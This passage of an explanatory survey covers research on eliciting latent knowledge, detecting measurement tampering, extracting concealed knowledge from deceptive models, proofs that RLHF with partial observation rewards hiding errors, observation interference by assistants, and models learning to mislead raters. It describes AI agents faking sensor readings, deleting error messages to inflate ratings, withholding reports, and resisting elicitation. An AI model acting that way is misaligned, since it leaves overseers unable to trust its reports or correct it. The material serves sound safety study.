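| A thief takes it, and people can tell from the video | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a convincing fake | No | Yes |

The training questions cover only cases where people can tell what happened, and both reporters answer all of those correctly. If the people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies the mistakes. A vault system that chose its plans with a human simulator's help would still have an incentive to fool the camera.

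The translator's answers distinguish between situations that look the same on video, so developers might try rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers at random.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that it would produce a translator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that developers can't be sure training will produce a translator. In their example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about those measurements but not about sunshine, which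 the reports leave out. One agent might give its own best guess about everything, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. Perfectly accurate feedback on the questions the developers can check would reward both.

According to the theorem, no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy may still produce an honest agent, but developers would need some other reason to believe it had.

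*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. The model has a pattern to extrapolate from, but it has never had feedback from an ideal evaluator, so it might give answers that would satisfy a very observant person instead of true ones.

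### When two causes give the same reading

Developers could also examine the predictor's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. The sensors normally agree because they all respond to the same diamond, but after tampering they agree because someone designed the false readings to match. If the predictor produces these two kinds of forecast by different mechanisms, a program might be able to detect the difference.

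Paul Christiano has used tests for prime numbers to show how this could fail. Fermat's test checks a number n by dividing aⁿ by n, where a is a smaller number. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. But 561 passes for every a, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17.

A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no factors other than 1 and itself. The number 561 is not prime but passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors (3, 11 and 17) gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Mathematicians call numbers like this Carmichael numbers.

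In the comparison, passing the test corresponds to a camera image of a diamond. Primes correspond to cases where the diamond is there, and Carmichael numbers to cases where someone has faked the image. A number picked at random would almost never be a Carmichael number. But someone searching for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes might find almost nothing but Carmichael numbers. Similarly, random actions would almost never produce a convincing fake diamond, but a system that searches for plans whose videos look good might produce one.

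Better tests than Fermat's exist. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 is not prime. However, there is no obvious way to get from Fermat's test to this one automatically. A predictor might have learned the equivalent of Fermat's test and contain nothing that distinguishes a real diamond from a fake. In that case, neither a direct translator nor an examination of the predictor's calculations would reveal the difference.

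Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. He still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a general result of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Four datasets with known answers

In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four datasets to study the vault problem experimentally. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a label for what really happened. In the trusted part of each dataset, the examples are easy and the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, the examples are more varied and some are fake positives.

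A detector may learn from the texts, the measurements and the knowledge of which examples are trusted. The researchers withhold the true labels for the untrusted examples and use them only to score the detector and to set an upper bound on its performance. A developer could face the same situation after training a model to imitate people and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The developer would have understood the model's early behaviour but might not understand its behaviour after the reinforcement learning.

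| Dataset | Intended outcome | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object stays in a Python list | The list's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and altered code fakes the shine and the printout |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews transactions | The AI copies the bank's website and emails the auditor a false change of address |
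| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list of editing rules | The edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Other rules add similar features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of its test cases | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and passes on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The diamond examples come from templates for the actions of a robber and a protector. Training uses 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted examples are fake positives. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the "true" labels in that dataset are GPT-4's interpretations of fiction. Roger and colleagues call their text-properties task very artificial and convoluted.

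They score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive outscores a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two fakes scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The real positive has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give fakes higher scores than real positives.

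The measure ignores examples where a measurement came out negative. If good code fails its tests, the developer loses some good code, but bad code that passes may end up in a product and train the model to write more bad code.

### Looking for the truth inside a predictor

Each technique uses a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements from the text. The model summarises the text as a list of numbers called an embedding. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The embedding contains information about whether all the measurements will be positive, since the model learned to predict that. The probe is supposed to find separate information about the outcome.

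One simple baseline trains a model on the trusted examples and relies on it to handle the others correctly. Another trains a model to predict the measurements on all the examples, in case it is less confident about fakes. These baselines don't look for separate information. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses examples where the measurements disagree. If the vault's contents print as "Diamond" but have the wrong hardness, someone has probably tampered with something. Researchers train a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, where nobody has tampered. They then apply it to examples where every measurement is positive, hoping that successful tampering resembles the failed tampering in the training examples.

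Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group mixes real and fake positives, without labels to distinguish them. The method works if fake positives look stranger than real ones, so that the probe assigns them a higher probability of being untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure first removes what the embedding contains about the measurements. Let d be the average embedding of untrusted examples with all measurements positive, minus the average embedding of the other untrusted examples. Scaling d to length 1 gives a direction n, and each embedding z becomes

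z − (z · n)n.

For instance, if n is (0.6, 0.8) and z is (2, 1), then z · n is 2 and the new embedding is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along n. The researchers then train a probe on the new embeddings of the trusted examples. The probe can no longer simply predict the combined measurements, so it may instead predict whether the diamond is there.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It trains the model to predict individual measurements on all the examples, but leaves out the untrusted positives when training it to predict whether every measurement will be positive. The untrusted positives include the fakes, which would teach the model to base this combined prediction on signs of tampering. Without them, the combined prediction may depend only on whether the diamond is there.

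### How well the techniques worked

The techniques did best where the measurements were easiest to predict.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting individual measurements | Against the simple baselines | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | All four techniques did better | Disputed (see below) |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | The three probes did better, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
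| Text properties | 0.84 | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing did better | Below |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No technique did better | Well below |

On the diamonds, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. An AUROC of 0.93 means that a fake outscores a real positive in about 7 of every 100 random pairs. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the techniques come to the ceiling, which is training on the true labels. They write in one place that no technique comes close to it, and in another that four come close to matching it. In an accompanying post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they make the more cautious claim that none comes close.

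A developer using a detector also has to decide which scores are suspicious. Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of the diamond examples as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. Without using true labels, they set a threshold meant to let 5 per cent of fakes through. It let through 3.8 per cent with the tampering probe and 3.5 per cent with the dirtiness probe.

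Other checks make the diamond results look less impressive. When the researchers replaced the program's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores hardly changed, so the detectors may depend largely on patterns in the templates and very little on what the model had learned about code. The reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning is also in doubt, because a version that left out the untrusted positives scored 0.90, about the same as the full method. Training on individual measurements from those examples seems to have contributed nothing.

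On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5. They had learned a feature that separated real positives from fakes, but they tended to score the fakes higher. A developer without true labels would have no way to detect this.

### Why failed tampering helps

Probing for evidence of tampering was the best technique on most of the datasets, but it works only if failed attempts at tampering leave traces. If a thief hacks only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. When an honest attempt to guard the diamond fails, both cameras usually show an empty pedestal. Disagreement between measurements therefore gives the developer examples of tampering without anyone having to identify them by hand. This is also why Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than other things a model might know.

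Two of the datasets lack this feature. A program with an innocent bug often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. Measurements in the text-properties dataset can also disagree by chance. The researchers can't tell whether their techniques failed on the programs because the techniques are weak or because the dataset is unrealistic.

The probe failed on one version of the stories, in which the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred, and a successful deception leaves no evidence. Some variants that trained a new model, instead of a probe on the existing one, scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

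Training could make traces of tampering rarer. If developers reward a system only when all its measurements are positive, training removes tampering that fakes only some of them but leaves tampering that fakes them all. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the system with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements and running it where its tampering does less harm.

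People and GPT-4 wrote all the tampering in these experiments in advance, and it didn't change in response to the detectors. But an agent trained against a detector can learn to get past it, as one did in DeepMind's experiment with movable blocks. Roger and colleagues recommend a similar test for their own techniques.

### Models that withhold what they know

The predictors in the 2023 study were never asked about the diamond, so they weren't hiding anything. Later researchers have mostly worked with models that give false answers or none. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the text contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained some models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without revealing it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues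 (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that they don't admit to when asked.

Secrets that researchers create, like these, may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for a case they hadn't created. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes correct ones, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

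Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers on 90 such questions: having the model continue a plain text instead of a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it further on honesty in unrelated subjects. Asking the models to judge whether their own answers were false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. No method removed all the false answers. The researchers could check the results because the facts are available elsewhere, but an owner who has only a camera has no other source to check against.

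*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect several possible details of a crime and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto takes questions that a model answers correctly and computes the average difference between its internal responses to the right and wrong options. A new option scores higher the further the model's internal response to it lies in the direction of that difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four options score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model chooses the last. The gap of 0.6 between the second option and the chosen one suggests that the model recognised the second as correct.

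The method identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models instructed to deceive. On questions that the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. It also distinguished concealed knowledge from knowledge that developers had removed with a procedure called unlearning. After unlearning, accuracy fell to the level for questions that the model had never been able to answer.

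The results show that a model can hold a readable answer that it doesn't give. The method can find a similar direction without being given the right answers. But Dingeto measured its accuracy on questions with known answers, where the true option is also the one people believe, so high accuracy can't show whether the probe has found what a direct translator would report or what a human simulator would. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise its internal responses could defeat the method. Model size may matter too, since *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger models conceal knowledge better.

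An elicitation method that works on a model that hides its secret poorly may fail on a more capable one. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore built models that resist elicitation. The task is to find security flaws in code, and a weaker model acts as the overseer. Before the training, the stronger model found about 71 per cent of the hard flaws in the test set, and the overseer found about 8 per cent.

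The researchers wanted the finished model to meet three conditions: it should report the flaws that the overseer could find and withhold the others, keep withholding them when someone tries to extract them, and retain the information it withholds. If the model lacked that information, a failed attempt to extract it would prove nothing about the extraction method. Their strongest model was substantially more resistant to extraction than earlier ones and also met the other two conditions. It resisted ten rounds of questioning by the overseer, but only partly resisted further training.

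Finke and colleagues checked that the model still had the answers by looking for them in its written reasoning, which they hid from the people and models trying to extract the answers. A developer who could read that reasoning would have found many of the flaws there. The model is therefore a test for methods that rely on outputs or on retraining, and the researchers expect that stronger methods than the ones they tried may succeed.

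## What is proved about observers with a partial view

If people can't extract what a model knows, they have to judge its work by what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves what can go wrong when the raters in RLHF see only part of what an agent did. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant may have a reason to reduce what a person sees even when it shares the person's goals and so gains nothing from a good rating.

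### The true return and the return as judged

In one attempt at a task, an agent passes through a sequence of states, s. The true return G(s) is the total reward that those states deserve. The rater sees only the observations O(s), such as a log of the agent's commands, and forms a belief B about what might have happened. The rater then judges the attempt by the average return under that belief:

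G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the rater considers possible.

Averaging over all the attempts that the agent's policy π might produce gives the policy's true value and its value as judged:

J(π) = E[G(s)] and J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)].

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between two attempts according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula applied to G_obs. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything. It therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs when comparisons are unlimited and the state determines the observations.

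The rater's overestimation error on an attempt s is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the rater's underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy π.

Suppose an agent installs software, and success is worth 1 and failure 0 (all numbers here are invented). The rater takes a log without errors as proof of success. An honest policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and leaves its errors in the log. Another policy succeeds only half the time but deletes every error message, so its log is always clean.

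| Policy | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

RLHF favours hiding errors, which looks better by 0.3 and is worse by 0.2.

Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. The definition depends on the rater's errors and the agent's score, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

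The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J. The agent corrects the rater's pessimism, but the correction isn't worth the loss in J. For example, a PhD student meets with an advisor for an hour a week and could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the whole hour explaining it, the advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time to plan what comes next.

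### Why at least one failure must appear

Lang and colleagues prove that, if observations have no randomness, at least one of these two failures occurs whenever partial observation leads RLHF to the wrong policy. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

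The proof is short. For any attempt, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) equals G_obs(s) − G(s), because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. By the equation above, E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger too, which means that

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

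At least one bracket must be positive. π_obs shows deceptive inflation if overestimation has risen, and overjustification if underestimation has fallen. In the invented example, the brackets are 0.5 and 0, which sum to the apparent gain of 0.3 plus the true loss of 0.2.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how serious they are. An overestimate doesn't prove that a policy is bad. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best available action looks better than it is because the rater can't distinguish it from something more valuable. In another, RLHF picks an action that is better than it looks but still not the best. Experiments are needed to measure how often training leads to deception. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100 per cent.

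### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

Lang and colleagues give a more detailed example with a less naive rater. An agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10, and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages by adding a suffix to the command. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater dislikes concealment.

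A log that mentions only the driver has two explanations. The agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A log that shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

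With r = 1, the agent has an incentive to hide errors unless a rater who sees a silent log is more than 83 per cent sure that a failure occurred. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

More suspicious raters might seem to be the answer, but suspicion can cause overjustification. The table shows two settings with r = 1.

| Policy after installing the driver | J, if CUDA works half the time | J_obs, if h = 0.5 | J, if CUDA works one time in ten | J_obs, if h = 0.9 |
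|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time and h is 0.5, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors, but RLHF favours hiding them. When the installation rarely succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But if the log then shows no CUDA output, a rater with h = 0.9 thinks the agent probably hid a failure. RLHF therefore favours trying to install CUDA even though it will almost certainly fail, because the failure will appear in the log.

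If CUDA works sometimes, but less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because it produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping.

Another example involves installing NumPy, a Python package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The best policy is to install it quietly, but RLHF favours one of two worse policies, depending on how readily the rater assumes that silence means success. If the rater assumes this readily, RLHF favours an agent that never tries to install NumPy and gets the credit anyway. If the rater is less trusting, RLHF favours printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. With a 50 per cent chance of successful installation and a penalty of 1 for the long log, RLHF switches between these policies when the rater thinks there is a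 30 per cent chance that silence means success.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Designers who know what a rater believes can correct for those beliefs, as Lang and Forré illustrate with the robot hand. Lang and colleagues had earlier tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the CUDA and NumPy examples. They looked for a reward function that explained the rater's choices given the rater's beliefs. This method chose the right policy in three of the four versions, while ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's choices also fit reward functions that would have led to bad behaviour.

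In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the suffix that hides errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and both are worth 11. A reward function that values success with the suffix at 21 and success without it at 1 has the same average, so it fits the rater's choices equally well. An agent trained on it would always use the suffix, and collecting more comparisons would not correct the mistake.

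Lang and colleagues call the part of the return that no comparison can reveal the ambiguity, and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here im Γ is the set of returns that some reward function over states could produce, and ker B is the set of changes to the return that average to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. In the NumPy example, the only element in both sets is zero, so the rater's choices determine the return up to a constant. In such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When some ambiguity remains, the corrected method can infer a reward function whose best policy is even worse than the policy ordinary RLHF would choose.

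The method also depends on the raters' beliefs, which nobody knows exactly. People don't form beliefs about every state of a complicated computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the features that matter to the rater. Another option is to combine many ratings based on a partial view with a few based on a full view, which take more effort to collect. Raters could also question the agent about what they didn't see, but they would need a way to elicit what it knows.

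J_obs would equal J if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly, knew how the environment works and reasoned perfectly. The rater could still misjudge a particular attempt, but the errors would cancel out on average. In the invented example, a rater who knew that the agent deletes every error message would value its clean logs at 0.5 instead of 1, so hiding errors would no longer look better than showing them.

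### An assistant that shares the person's goals

Emmons and colleagues analyse partially observable assistance games. In these games, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world, each sees part of it, and both receive the same reward. Only the person knows the preferences that determine the reward. The reward depends on what happens, not on a rating, so the assistant gains nothing merely by making its work look good.

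This can reverse the incentive to hide errors. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

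To define interference, Emmons and colleagues first define what makes one signal less informative than another. A message that says only whether it is freezing outside is less informative than a thermometer reading, because anyone with the reading can produce the message but nobody can recover the reading from the message. In symbols, let P(· | s) and P̂(· | s) be the probabilities of each signal in state s. P̂ is at most as informative as P if some function F, possibly a random one, satisfies

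F(X) ~ P̂(· | s) whenever X ~ P(· | s), for every state s.

F must work without knowing the state. P̂ is strictly less informative if no such function turns P̂ back into P.

An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a strictly more informative view. An assistant that blocks a camera because it can't do the job any other way isn't interfering under this definition.

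### Three reasons to show less

One reason to interfere is to pass on private information. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but the user can't. The assistant can't write to the user, but it can remove versions from the list, so it removes the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. A user who picks from the shortened list always succeeds, even without knowing that the assistant changed it. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant shortens the list.

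The assistant doesn't need to do this if it has no private information, meaning that the person's observations already determine everything the assistant sees. It also doesn't need to if it can send the person unlimited messages, since it could then show the full list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues don't expect messages to solve the problem completely in practice, because reading them takes time and people may not understand them.

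The assistant may also interfere to learn what the user prefers. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for a more important job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both computers specialise in ordinary processors, the user's choice shows only which brand they prefer. The assistant can learn the stronger preference by making one computer appear to specialise in graphics chips and seeing which one the user picks.

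The right computer is worth 1 for the early job and 10 for the later one. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the false description lowers the average value of the early choice from 1 to 0.5, because the user can no longer choose by brand. But it raises the average value of the later choice from 5 to 10, because the assistant no longer has to guess. The user therefore benefits overall from the false description, which raises the average total from 6 to 10.5.

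This reason disappears if the user follows the best possible strategy. For example, the user and assistant could agree that picking the computer on the left means "I prefer graphics chips", whatever the two computers are. Emmons and colleagues consider such a convention implausible. A more practical remedy is to let the user state the preference. They prove that if both sides can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the user takes observations at face value and chooses naturally. However, asking becomes tiresome when the assistant has many decisions to make.

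The remaining reason is to make the choice easier for a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected value and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option.

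| What the user reads (β = 1) | Value of the better option | Chance of choosing it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 (expected) | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 7 or 1 | 99.9% or 73.1% | 3.86 |

The manual leads to more mistakes when the options differ by only 1, and this outweighs its small advantage when they differ by 7. Free communication doesn't help, because neither side has private information in this example. The reason to prefer the summary disappears if the person always chooses the better option or is erratic enough. With β = 0.1, the manual yields about 2.60 and the summary about 2.40.

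The difference at β = 1 is less than 2 per cent, and it depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues also suggest, plausibly, that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. They didn't test the model on people.

### Judging the whole policy

A classic theorem holds that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. The shortened list of CUDA versions seems to contradict this, since the user does better with less information.

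Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's whole policy as well as its individual actions. Removing some versions counts as interference when judged as a single action, because someone who knows only that the assistant removed them has less information than someone with the full list. The policy of always removing incompatible versions does not count as interference, because someone who knows the policy can learn from the shortened list which versions work. Nobody could produce that list from the full one without knowing about compatibility, so it is not less informative.

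They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. If an optimal assistant interferes in this sense, another policy has the same effects on the world but gives the person a more informative view. The person can use the function F to turn the new observations into signals just like the old ones, and act exactly as before. The new pair earns the same reward, so it is also optimal.

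This argument doesn't finish the proof, because there are infinitely many policies and each replacement might itself be replaceable by a more informative one. Emmons and colleagues therefore choose, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the state on average. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal and would leave the person less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

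The result extends the classic theorem to two parties who share a goal. It doesn't hold for every game, since extra information can leave all the players worse off when their interests conflict. It also assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy and responds optimally. A user who picks a computer without thinking of the choice as a message, or who makes more mistakes with a manual, doesn't meet that condition.

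A person who knows the assistant's policy can still hold accurate beliefs about the world when the assistant interferes. Interference makes the person less certain, but a well-calibrated person who is 80 per cent sure will still be right 80 per cent of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore avoid the word "deception". The naive rater in the installation example can be misled, because they treat a clean log the same way whether the agent shows its errors or hides them.

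### When hiding costs more than it gains

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shop. A person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality for some of the products. The assistant can hide products but can't send messages, and its best strategy is to hide those with the lowest expected second quality. Hiding a product steers the person away from a poor second quality but may remove the product with the best first quality.

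The simulations used 30,000 trials per setting, but the extreme cases can be worked out directly.

| Products hidden | Reliable person, assistant sees nothing | Reliable person, assistant sees every second quality | Person picks at random, assistant sees every second quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
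| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A reliable person here always picks the visible product with the best first quality. If the assistant knows nothing, each product it hides lowers the average result. If it knows every product's second quality, hiding two or three products is best, and hiding four makes no use of what the person knows. When the person picks at random, the assistant should hide all but one product and so make the choice itself.

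The simulations showed the same pattern in intermediate cases. The more second qualities the assistant could see, the more products it did best to hide. When it could see two of them, it did best to hide four products from a person who chose almost at random, but the loss from hiding grew as the person became more reliable.

### A rule against all interference

A rule against all interfering actions would stop an agent from discarding error messages that it could just as easily show. It would also forbid the shortened list of CUDA versions and the summary of the manual, both of which help the user. It might require an assistant to keep repeating which operating system version is installed, because the formal definition doesn't account for what the person already knows.

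How much harm the rule does depends on what else the assistant can do. If the assistant and the person can freely exchange clear messages, the assistant doesn't need to shorten lists or describe computers falsely. The designers can then ban both practices without losing anything, provided the person makes good use of the messages. The ban still harms people who make worse decisions when they see more. Emmons and colleagues conclude that interference isn't always bad, and suggest that assistants could disclose it and let users override it. Under their theorem, disclosure clearly helps, because a user who knows how the assistant shortened a list can learn more from it.

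A rule against interference at the policy level would in theory have no downside if the person responded optimally, but it would be very hard to enforce because an inspector would have to compare the assistant's whole policy with every alternative. The rule would also cover things the assistant didn't do. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle in front of the person, it withholds information that a harmless attempt would have revealed.

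All the helpful cases assume that the assistant shares the person's goals. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an example in which it doesn't. An AI in a nuclear command system gets its reward for preventing launches, and can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it hasn't read. A human commander wants to launch only if the report predicts an attack. The commander gains 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one.

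If the report has a 30 per cent chance of predicting an attack, a commander without it won't launch, so the AI withholds it. The commander then averages 0.4 instead of the 1 that the report would have guaranteed. If the chance is 70 per cent, a commander without the report would launch, so the AI delivers the report. Requiring the AI to state its beliefs honestly wouldn't help, because it has no belief about the report's contents to conceal.

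Ward and colleagues prove that, in a two-player game, the recipient's expected payoff is highest when the other player is truthful, provided that the recipient responds optimally and the other player affects the recipient's payoff only by influencing the recipient's decisions. Under those conditions, banning deception cannot lower the recipient's expected payoff.

An inspector who sees an agent delete lines from a log usually can't tell from that alone whether the agent is helping the user or inflating its score. Because of the theorem about RLHF, designers have a reason to suspect that it is inflating its score if its training depended on ratings of a partial view. A narrower rule would let an assistant simplify what the user sees but require it to leave the evaluator's record complete, including every error message. This would remove the reward for hiding errors only if evaluators could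 follow the full record, and they may still get only a partial view from a log of several thousand lines.

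## Language models that mislead human raters

The proofs about partial observation do not show how often training teaches a model to mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train language models on two tasks with known correct answers, and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training. Lang and colleagues, who defined deceptive inflation, consider this study the closest to their own work.

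In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options, and wrote an argument for its choice. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, 34 on average.

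Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

Having people give the rewards during training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

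Training barely changed how often the models were right. But people approved of their work more often, and made more mistakes in judging it.

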